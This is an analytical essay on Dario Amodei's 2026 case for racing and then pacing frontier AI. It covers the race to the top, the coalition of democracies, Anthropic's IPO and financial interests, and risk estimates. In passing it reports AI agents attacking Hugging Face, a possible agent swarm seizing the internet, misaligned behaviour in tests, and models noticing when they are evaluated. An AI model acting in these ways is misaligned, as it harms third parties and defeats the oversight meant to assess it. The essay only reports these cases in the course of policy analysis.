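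The 20 percent figure for abstaining has another weakness. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and holds that the danger depends heavily on the choices of builders and societies. If so, the 20 percent is mostly the result of other developers' decisions to race. Suppose three developers each take the other two's racing as given, and each find that joining the race lowers the risk from 20 percent to 17. All three race, and each may be right about its own decision, even if the risk would be only 10 percent were all three to hold back. To claim credit for being a safer leader, each would also have to believe it was the safest of the three, and at most one of them can be right.

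### Whether others would build it anyway

In January 2026, Amodei made his fullest case that powerful AI is coming regardless. He wrote that the formula is so simple that such systems almost emerge spontaneously from the right data and enough computation, and that their creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. Several companies work at or near the frontier, which supports his argument, and none of them holds a secret that the others need.

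But the history of the transistor shows at most that someone would build powerful AI eventually, while the necessity claim is about the next few years. Even if a technology is inevitable, it could arrive in 2030 or in 2045, and the later date would leave more time for safety work.

In 2024 Amodei gave a different explanation, that powerful market forces drive the technology. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of tech executives, agrees about the money. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he denies that anything about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and so changes what companies find profitable. Amodei's January essay partly answers this by noting that, with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even simple measures such as controls on chip exports had made little headway with American policymakers.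 That is good evidence that restraint is hard, but he was writing to change those policymakers' minds, which would make little sense if he thought it impossible.

Karpf also notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to pace. This may make it less plausible that others would be "nearly as fast" without the company. A developer in fourth place could leave with little effect on the rest, but if the leader left, its rivals would no longer be hurrying to match its releases, and the whole field might slow by more than the leader's margin.

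The claim that rivals would build "nearly as fast" also limits the benefits a careful leader can offer. If rivals are only a few months behind, the leader controls the most capable models for only those few months. A longer lead would give it more influence, but it would have to build faster to get one. A developer that claims to add almost nothing to the pace and a great deal to the outcome needs to explain how it can do both.

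### Racing to the top

Amodei's explanation is the race to the top, his strategy of making rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. In Part 2 he writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that its analyses of risk improve public oversight. Its practices also help it hire. He says that many of the thousands of people who have joined did so because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about it. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks that people underestimate it because it happens implicitly.

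Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has made the sharpest objection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" still woefully inadequate, which makes this a bad trade. In the sum, he thinks 2 points for influence on rivals is too high and 3 points for acceleration is too low. He likes the recruiting story, but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is.

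Amodei had anticipated a version of this objection. He wrote that the race to the top means showing by example that responsible practices are possible, not building faster. This describes his intentions, but Mowshowitz's objection is about effects. A rival that sees Anthropic release a better model will hurry to match it, whatever Anthropic meant by the release. Amodei accepts that there is a real tension, since the strategy works better for the leading company and a leader speeds up the field. As evidence that Anthropic takes this tension seriously, he says it has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

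In a footnote Amodei adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't the leader. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company in second place keeps half of each benefit and adds only 1 point of acceleration. The risk is then 20 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 18 percent. The risk from leading is slightly lower than that if leading adds 3 points of acceleration, and clearly higher if it adds 7. The footnote therefore leaves open whether a company with Anthropic's aims should want to be first at all. Aiming for second place would still be a milder form of racing, and Mowshowitz raises the same possibility when he says that a company can race to the top from second place.

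Events after the September essay partly test the theory. Anthropic promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators. Soon afterwards Altman announced that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By November Amodei could report that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. A rival quickly copied a burdensome promise, as the theory predicts. But Altman also said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company therefore had strong reasons of its own to accept outside scrutiny. Anthropic can claim some of the credit, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much.

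### The coalition of democracies

In Anthropic's one-sentence version, the worse actor is a less careful developer. In Amodei's essays it is usually an autocracy, above all China. In 2024 Amodei called AI-powered authoritarianism too terrible to contemplate and proposed an "entente strategy" as his best guess at how to prevent it. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear, even if temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that backed it (the "carrot"). The offer was modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that as more countries joined, even the worst adversaries would be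 better off giving up the competition than fighting a superior foe.

Acceleration counts as a harm in the sum above, but it is part of this plan. In January 2026 Amodei relied less on outrunning the autocracies and more on holding them back. He argued that chip controls would slow them for a few years, which democracies could "spend" on building more carefully while still comfortably winning. He wrote in a footnote that he did not think more than a few years was possible, since the autocracies would eventually make their own chips. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He also said that failing to stay ahead would create a racing dynamic. On this view, a lead allows democracies to be careful because nobody is close enough behind to make them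 hurry.

Even if all of this is right, it may show that the democracies should not all stop, but it does not show that Anthropic has to race. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be there. Alberto judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. Anthropic claims, in a paper that sketches two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. If both are right, another American company would most likely replace Anthropic at the front. The case for Anthropic racing then depends on how much more careful it is than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a comparison with Beijing cannot show that.

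Lawfare reports that Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. But in September he admitted that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had happened at Anthropic, which weakens the claim that Anthropic would be a safer leader. Anthropic's incidents were less severe, so it may still be safer. A defender could add that democracies need several strong companies to keep their lead, and that losing any one of them would shrink it.

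Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the organisation behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, attacks the entente itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he warns that if the United States fights China in an AGI race, "the only winners will be machines". He means that neither side would control what it had built. If he is right, it makes no difference which country leads. In the invented sum, both benefits would then disappear, leaving only the acceleration, and the risk with the developer in the race would be 23 percent. The argument therefore depends on whether careful developers can keep control of such systems. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz observes that he has to believe it, because nothing else would justify the race to the top.

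Another objection is that autocracy at home doesn't prove danger abroad. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats authoritarianism as an internal characteristic of a country and quotes Amodei's concession that the Chinese people themselves are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI for repression. This is a useful reply to anyone who equates autocracy with aggression, but it does not settle much, because Amodei fears that a country with the most powerful AI could overpower all others. That power could tempt even a government with no history of aggression.

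The entente also has defenders outside the industry. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) welcomes its combination of threats and rewards. He argues that democracies could offer autocracies the benefits of AI in exchange for peace, then use the technology to defeat censorship until the Chinese people demanded democratic reform. That could take years, and a government that saw it coming would have little reason to accept the first reward. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* accepts Amodei's view of the scale of the problem but treats coordination among democracies as only the beginning. The institute wants a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, so that the people exposed to the danger help write the rules.

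### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

In his 2026 essays, Amodei takes conflicting positions on whether slowing down is possible. In January he wrote that recent years had made it clear that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that if all the companies in democratic countries slowed, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. On 12 September he wrote in bold type that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. One of the three steps he proposed was to set joint limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, which is close to what he had dismissed in January.

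The September essay attributes the change to faster progress from recursive self-improvement and to the attack on Hugging Face. Both concern the danger, so they make a slowdown more desirable, but neither makes China more willing to join one or creates the enforcement mechanism he had complained was missing.

In a passage of that essay headed "Why Pace?", Amodei recalls that people had floated a pause as early as 2023. He says it made little sense then because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

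This is a reasonable defence of his position in 2023, but it does not explain his position in January 2026. In 2023 the objection to a pause was that the time would be useless, but by January it was that nobody could obtain one. By then, models were writing much of Anthropic's code, and Amodei reported that misaligned behaviour had appeared in the company's own tests. In September he links to the January essay for its account of the risks, but when he explains why he now favours slowing, he does not mention that he had called slowing untenable there.

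The two essays can be reconciled. In January Amodei allowed for a slight moderation, and said there was a decent chance that much more significant action would become warranted if stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger appeared. He can say that this evidence came and he did what he had promised. In September he wanted an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which is less than the few years he thought chip controls could provide, and he insisted that progress would still seem fast. On this reading, he has become willing to use more of the lead, and "substantially slowing" in January meant something more drastic than what he proposed in September.

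The January plan depended on denying chips to the autocracies, but Amodei wrote at the time that American policymakers had largely rejected that approach. By November, according to Mowshowitz, he was arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, while still asking Congress for three bills to hold China back. So he now seems to think the existing lead is large enough to allow some slowing. He may well be right, but then either the lead grew in between or slowing was more feasible in January than he had said, and he should have told readers which.

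Part 2 makes the change harder to see. Amodei writes that he "continue[s] to think" that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. But in January he ruled out stopping and substantial slowing, whereas in November he rules out stopping and pausing, and makes a slowdown the centrepiece of his proposed law. He deserves credit for changing his mind when the evidence changed, and few executives would have done it so publicly. But Anthropic was racing throughout those months, partly because it claimed that nobody could slow the technology. The people bearing the risk need to know whether Amodei now thinks that claim was false all along.

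### Whether rivals could slow together

In his January essay, Amodei based his case against coordination on incentives. He argued that the prize is enormous and nobody can enforce a deal, so nobody will keep one. In the same essay he criticized pessimists for using this kind of reasoning to predict that AI will seek power. He said they mistake a vague conceptual argument about incentives for proof, and that clean-sounding stories often turn out to be wrong. Predictions about how governments will respond to an unprecedented danger deserve the same caution. His own plan also suggests a way to enforce a deal. If the autocracies need foreign chips so badly that export controls could delay them for years, the democracies could use that time to offer chips in return for inspections, or threaten to withhold them.

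In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which was direct evidence of interest in slowing down. Amodei linked to it in September when he took up the phrase. The letter cannot bind the employers of those who wrote it, but it is relevant to whether a slowdown is feasible, because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of skilled people. If responsible practices spread between companies through recruits, as Amodei says they do, a wish to slow down together could spread in the same way.

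Chief executives then backed the proposal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", and Alberto adds that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported it. Hassabis's July essay had already proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown, but the design requires joint action under American leadership. This leaves Google DeepMind free to keep racing until such a body exists. Still, Hassabis treats the lack of a joint slowdown as a problem governments could solve, whereas Amodei in January had treated it as a fact of geopolitics.

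Agreement between executives is still far from a slowdown. Amodei warns that some useful coordination is legally challenging and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Legislation is also slow, and in June Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. According to The Indian Express, he therefore proposed in September that companies voluntarily set standards together while legislators work, and that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

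Governments were much less welcoming of the slowdown than the companies were. Alberto reports that Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of the governance of AI. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen. By November, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded, but the hotline does not limit what either government builds.

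These reactions support part of what Amodei said in January. He argued that an agreement among Western companies would fail because autocracies would ignore it, and China's response gives no reason to expect otherwise. But he did not foresee that by the end of the year the heads of the leading American developers would all endorse slowing down, or that the American president would refuse.

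## Stated motives and financial interests

The leaders have reasons to race besides the necessity claim. They write much more about the good they hope to do than about what they stand to gain.

### The motives the leaders give

Amodei's account is the most personal. He recalls in Part 2 that he started out as a biologist hoping to find treatments for major diseases, some of which had affected him and his family. He moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else. In September he disclosed that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he discussed his father's death again in a message described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

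Amodei also has a personal interest, because his father died a few years before there was a cure for his illness. This gives him a strong reason to consider the harm of delay, which people who want AI to stop often leave out. He may give that harm more weight than would a reader whose main fear is losing control of the technology. Amodei says that he feels the urgency personally, so readers can take that possible bias into account.

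Altman writes very little about his own life. OpenAI's 2023 essay and his later ones appeal to abundance, faster science and the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Hassabis cites his lifelong conviction about what AGI could do for the world. Amodei puts the most weight on defending democracies, which he gives in Part 2 as his first reason for not stopping.

These motives are probably sincere. There is some evidence of this for Amodei, who was helping to write about the risks of AI in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. But all the motives concern benefits to other people, and a statement of motives has to include what the author gains.

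### "Talking your book"

Amodei came close to discussing this problem in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), where he explained why he and Anthropic had written so little about the benefits of AI. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, so he could change more by working on the risks. He disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he wanted to avoid the baggage of science fiction. He also worried that companies praising their own technology could sound like propagandists or seem to be distracting people from its downsides. He thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns.

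Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need hope as well as fear. In January 2026 he added that he had wanted to give them something inspiring to fight for, and that both supporters of faster AI and safety advocates had failed to do so.

In that passage he applied the worry about propaganda only to praise. A chief executive can also promote his own financial interests by warning people, if the warnings make his product sound powerful or his company unusually trustworthy. Anthropic's reputation depends largely on its concern about danger, so its warnings need the same scrutiny as its promises.

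### What the essays disclose about money and power

OpenAI's 2023 essay said the company had capped shareholders' returns and put a nonprofit in control so that the hope of unlimited profit would not tempt it to release something catastrophic. OpenAI at least acknowledged that the temptation exists, but it did not mention what its leaders stood to gain, so its account of its motives is incomplete.

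Altman disclosed less in September 2024. He argued in *The Intelligence Age* that unless the world built enough chips and power plants, AI would become a scarce resource that wars get fought over and mostly a tool for the rich. Nine days later, OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round. His argument may be sound, but he did not mention that he was raising money to buy the infrastructure he said the world needed. *The Gentle Singularity* does not mention his own gain either.

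In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that by using the term AGI he did not mean to reinterpret the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which reaching AGI would have affected Microsoft's rights to the technology. He called the footnote silly and said he was pre-empting silly journalism, but it shows that the use of the term could be worth a great deal of money to OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman had told a US Senate hearing that he held no equity in the company. Mentioning this in the essays would have helped his case, although a chief executive can gain in other ways.

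Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* has the best statement of motives in the group, but it is incomplete because he did not give the size of his own stake. He wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which implies that their wealth is large but not how large. He also named AI companies as a danger because they control data centres and the best models and can influence many millions of users. He acknowledged that this was "somewhat awkward" to say, and few executives would list their own firm as a possible tyrant.

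Hassabis describes the race as commercial as well as geopolitical, a general remark about incentives that also counts as gesturing at financial interests. His employer, Google, owned around 13 percent of Anthropic's shares at the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Google therefore makes money when its rival does well. When Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, he was backing a company in which his employer had a large investment.

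### Anthropic's stock market listing

By the time Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares to the public for months. In June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files before listing, and it includes the prospectus for investors.

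| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic submits its draft S-1 confidentially |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 26 October | The prospectus becomes public |
| 10 November | Anthropic sets a price range of $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November | The offer price is $83 |
| 19 November | Trading opens at $111.50 and closes at $97.17 |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes Part 2, and the shares close at $106.45 |

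Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most on record. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth more than $1.9 billion at the offer price. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes, so public shareholders cannot outvote them.

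Amodei sets out his motives in both autumn essays without mentioning Anthropic's stock listing there. In September he wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", and in Part 2 that it had given up revenue for its mission. Securities rules may explain some of the silence. When the L.A. Times asked Anthropic about its prospectus in October, the company declined to comment, citing the quiet period that regulators impose around an offering. But Anthropic had lawfully announced its filing in a few lines in June, and the prospectus was public by the time Part 2 appeared. The essay could have included a sentence on the founders' shares and votes, which investors could already read about in the prospectus.

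Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 percent, on the day Amodei published Part 2, in which he also announced that the company was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Other events may have contributed to the rise. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) notes that Anthropic was joining MSCI's global indexes at the close of trading that day, which obliged funds that track them to buy the shares. Investors were also speculating about strong November revenue and an announcement on encryption. The price was already volatile, having fallen to $73.85 five days earlier. Nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss. Founders had little chance to profit by selling that day, because they had agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year.

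### The same dangers in the prospectus

Shortly before Anthropic's filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would turn the possible end of civilisation into a risk factor, the standard kind of warning in a prospectus. Anthropic's risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Those of SpaceX, which had listed in June, took up 38 of more than 250 pages.

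| Subject | Amodei in the autumn essays | Anthropic in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet | Autonomous systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention" |
| Whether safeguards will work | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | There is "no assurance that our efforts will be successful" |
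| Recursive self-improvement | Developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | Models could pass on flaws to their successors and advance faster than the company can evaluate them |
| The delayed training run | A delay of at least six weeks, to meet a higher standard of safety | A delay of "more than a month", among the risks to the business |

Anthropic is more cautious about its future in its prospectus than Amodei is in his essays. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but the company tells investors that its models may notice when they are being tested, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports this sentence and finds little in the prospectus about what the company spends on safety. Anthropic has said separately that safety work received about 6 percent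 of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. In September Amodei had called the share of the company's efforts devoted to understanding, reducing and publicising the risks "substantial". Both statements can be true, because efforts include people as well as computers, but they would give investors and readers quite different impressions.

The essays describe harm to the public, while the prospectus typically describes how an accident or a loss of trust "could adversely affect our business", because its readers are deciding whether to buy shares. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company downplayed the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound as normal as possible. He also reads the core business plan as closing the loop of recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. That plan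 is hard to reconcile with "if at all". Amodei could answer that Anthropic means to automate its research gradually and under supervision, and in Part 2 he proposes a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. But a reader of the September essay would not have guessed that the company's commercial future might depend on the process he was warning about.

The law treats the two kinds of text differently. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue the company that issued them for their losses if its registration statement contains a false claim that would matter to a reasonable investor, or omits a fact that investors needed. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can be liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care.

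Someone who reads an essay and buys nothing has no comparable claim. Fraud generally requires that the speaker knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of fact and that someone was harmed by relying on it. Forecasts and sincere opinions seldom qualify. The listing narrowed the gap somewhat, since shareholders can sue over a deliberate or reckless falsehood in any public statement by the chief executive, including one about a training delay. For a similar reason, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, accepts that Anthropic did change its schedule, because the company had disclosed the delay in its prospectus a month before Part 2. Shareholders have this protection because they invested money, so it does not cover people who only bear the danger.

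Liability makes a prospectus more reliable on facts but not as an estimate of risk. Companies get into trouble for leaving out a danger but hardly ever for adding one, so their lawyers list everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks. John Coffee of Columbia Law School says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that once the SEC signs off on the disclosures, Anthropic's liability for securities fraud is limited if disaster strikes. The mention of existential risk in the prospectus therefore shows that Anthropic thought it prudent to warn investors, but not how likely the company thinks the disaster is.

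### The charge of self-interest

Critics have accused Anthropic of more than one kind of self-interest. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency at the time, wrote in October 2025 that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was trying to shape the rules in its own favour, and he thought its lobbying was hurting start-ups. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, but that law is a poor example of regulatory capture because its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In September, Amodei acknowledged accusations of regulatory capture, hype and "doomerism", but only as a consequence of Anthropic speaking out.

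Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to pace. This points to a different interest, because a rule that applies equally to everyone can still benefit the company in front. If a rival is three months of work behind and everyone then slows to half speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's current position, and the leader can sell the best model for longer before anyone matches it. Amodei told his readers that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure rivals that they would not lose out, but preserving commercial advantage would benefit the leading company most.

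The simplest criticism is that the warnings are advertising. Alberto reports that some people read the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the listing, though he judges the argument on its merits. Tech Trenches is harsher about Part 2, saying that "the only new thing on November 30 is the ticker". The post also notes that Anthropic released new models shortly after the first essay and shortly before the listing, so the products that currently bring in money arrived on time.

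The charge that these essays are advertising does not fit the September essay very well. Commentators immediately speculated that Anthropic might have to amend its filing, accept a lower valuation or postpone its share sale. A leader who cared only about the share price would have been safer writing about curing disease. Altman told Fortune on the same day that OpenAI would not list that year, because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready until the following year, so the delay may not have been an act of restraint. Both leaders had commercial reasons to sound responsible, but only Amodei was risking an imminent share sale.

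His strongest financial interest may come from Anthropic's spending commitments. The Tech Portal reports that these total about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. To meet these commitments, the company needs its sales to grow very quickly for years, and a long halt would hurt it far more than a six-week delay. Critics who ask whether the warnings help to sell shares have largely missed the more serious conflict, which is that these commitments give Anthropic a reason to underestimate the need to stop.

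### What the warnings cost

Amodei argues that Anthropic has lost money and part of its lead by being cautious. As evidence, he linked in Part 2 to one of his own posts on X, where he had defended the company in October against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Mowshowitz sets out the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's list included the company's aggressive filters against biological misuse, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, its clash with the US Department of War and a recent gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. His best example was the model Claude Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that Anthropic held it back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

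Calvin listed evidence for the opposite view, including compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of the company's safety policy that dropped its earlier promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also cited Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If that is true, anything that keeps Anthropic in first place serves its mission, and outsiders could not tell a commercial decision from a principled one. Amodei's footnote about companies that are not in the lead makes a more modest claim.

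Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's choices involved substantial sacrifices and does not suspect a scheme behind them. He says that in several cases, legitimate considerations the public could not see left Anthropic little choice. For example, holding back Mythos may have been the only responsible option for a model so capable at hacking, and a company that releases a dangerous product can lose far more than a few months' lead.

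Amodei gives no monetary figure for any of his examples. Anthropic could publish an estimate of the sales it lost by withholding Mythos, or name the contracts it refused. Without these details, readers can compare the sacrifice only with the company's growth, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than thirteen times what it had been a year earlier. Amodei also weakened his case in January when he wrote that some people had advised him to stop supporting regulation and export controls, but that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year he had been supporting them. The warnings have lost Anthropic goodwill with Sacks and with President Trump, who rejected the slowdown outright, but they do not seem to have put off many investors.

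### When motive matters

If Amodei argues from facts that anyone can examine, his shares are irrelevant, and the argument would be just as good if a rival or a critic had made it. OpenAI and METR both published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face, and other people can check whether a similar but more capable swarm would be dangerous. It would be a mistake to dismiss the argument because Amodei is a billionaire, or to accept it because he is a former biologist with a sad personal story.

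Motive matters when a premise rests on the author's testimony. Only Amodei and his colleagues know how often Anthropic gave up revenue for its mission, or whether rivals really changed their practices after hearing from recruits. An interested witness may be honest, but his word is weaker evidence if he would have said the same thing anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker. Suppose that a reader thinks it equally likely that a leader puts safety first or profit first. A leader who puts safety first would claim to have made sacrifices nine times in ten, and one who puts profit first would do so eight times in ten, because the claim is good for business. Hearing it barely changes the odds that he puts safety first:

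0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 percent

Suppose instead that he lets in outside evaluators who can publish what they find. A leader who puts safety first might do this six times in ten, and one who puts profit first only twice in ten. The same calculation then gives a 75 percent chance that he puts safety first, since 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Actions that an insincere leader would be reluctant to take are better evidence than statements he could easily make, so Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators should count for more than its account of its own history.

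Interests can also affect what an author leaves out. An essay can contain only accurate, public facts and still omit one that weakens its argument. Readers who know what the author stands to gain know what omissions to look for. With the September essay, they would check whether it mentioned the company's dependence on recursive self-improvement, which the company disclosed in its prospectus six weeks later.

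The hardest premises to assess are those about what an author believes or would do. Amodei writes in Part 2 that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He may mean it, but nobody else can observe what he believes, and a company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars has strong reasons not to conclude that it cannot build AI safely.

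## Estimates of the risk

Amodei has promised to stop if he ever concludes that Anthropic cannot build AI safely, but readers can learn little from that promise without knowing how dangerous he thinks building it is now. A complete estimate of the risk would give the harm, its likelihood, the period and the conditions. In their essays, the leaders describe the harms at length but mostly express the likelihood in words rather than numbers. Their best-known percentages come from interviews.

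### Likelihood in the essays

In 2023, OpenAI said it would operate as if the risks were existential and called success "far from guaranteed", but it did not estimate the probability of catastrophe. Someone could have signed that statement whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 50 percent.

In January 2026 Amodei said he did not intend to convey likelihood, but he still made several statements about it. According to extracts published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wrote that there was "a serious risk" of a major biological attack, with casualties potentially in the millions or more. He wrote that the risk would add up across millions of people over a few years, and that he would bet against attacks starting as soon as they became widely possible. He gave no numerical probability for such an attack, though he did write that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within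 one to five years.

People who agree on a verbal estimate of risk may have different odds in mind. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-backed neighbours a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who soon afterwards ran the CIA's office for such estimates, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

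The swarm warning of September 2026 is more specific. Amodei named a harm (a botnet that takes over the whole internet), a rough cost and a period of 6 to 12 months, or March to September 2027. But he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of this, which is a forecast of ability. The disaster would also require the swarm to be disposed to attack and the safeguards to fail. If the chances of those three things were 50, 20 and 10 percent, the disaster would have a 1 percent chance of happening within the year. If they were 90, 50 and 50 percent, the chance would be 22.5 percent. Both sets of numbers are invented, and both are consistent with what he wrote. His forecast is still unusually easy to test, because an outside evaluator could try new models on a simulated network long before the period ends.

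In the same essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong. In Part 2 he went further, saying that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. In these passages he gave no figures for the risk before or after the reduction. A fall from 40 percent to 10 percent and a fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent are both great reductions, but few people would call a remaining risk of 10 percent small.

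### Percentages from interviews

Amodei has given numbers when interviewers asked for them. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 he guessed things would go really well, but saw "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". His most quoted figure comes from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Asked on stage in September 2025 for his p(doom), AI slang for the probability of catastrophe, he said he hated the term and then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* adds that he was more interested in the other 75 percent, in which things go "really, really well".

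A year later he no longer wanted to give a number. On 12 September 2026, the day he published the first pacing essay, Anderson Cooper asked him on CNN whether AI could kill all humans and what the percentage was. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* reports that he answered that there was "some chance" of things going wrong, but that "it's not all that high". He said he used to talk in unconditional probabilities because it was easy.

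Readers can't tell whether Amodei's estimate had fallen. He argued that same day that AI had become drastically faster and that a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe, which would suggest a higher estimate. He may think 25 percent is "not all that high", or he may have been thinking only of human extinction when he spoke on CNN and of a wider range of disasters the year before.

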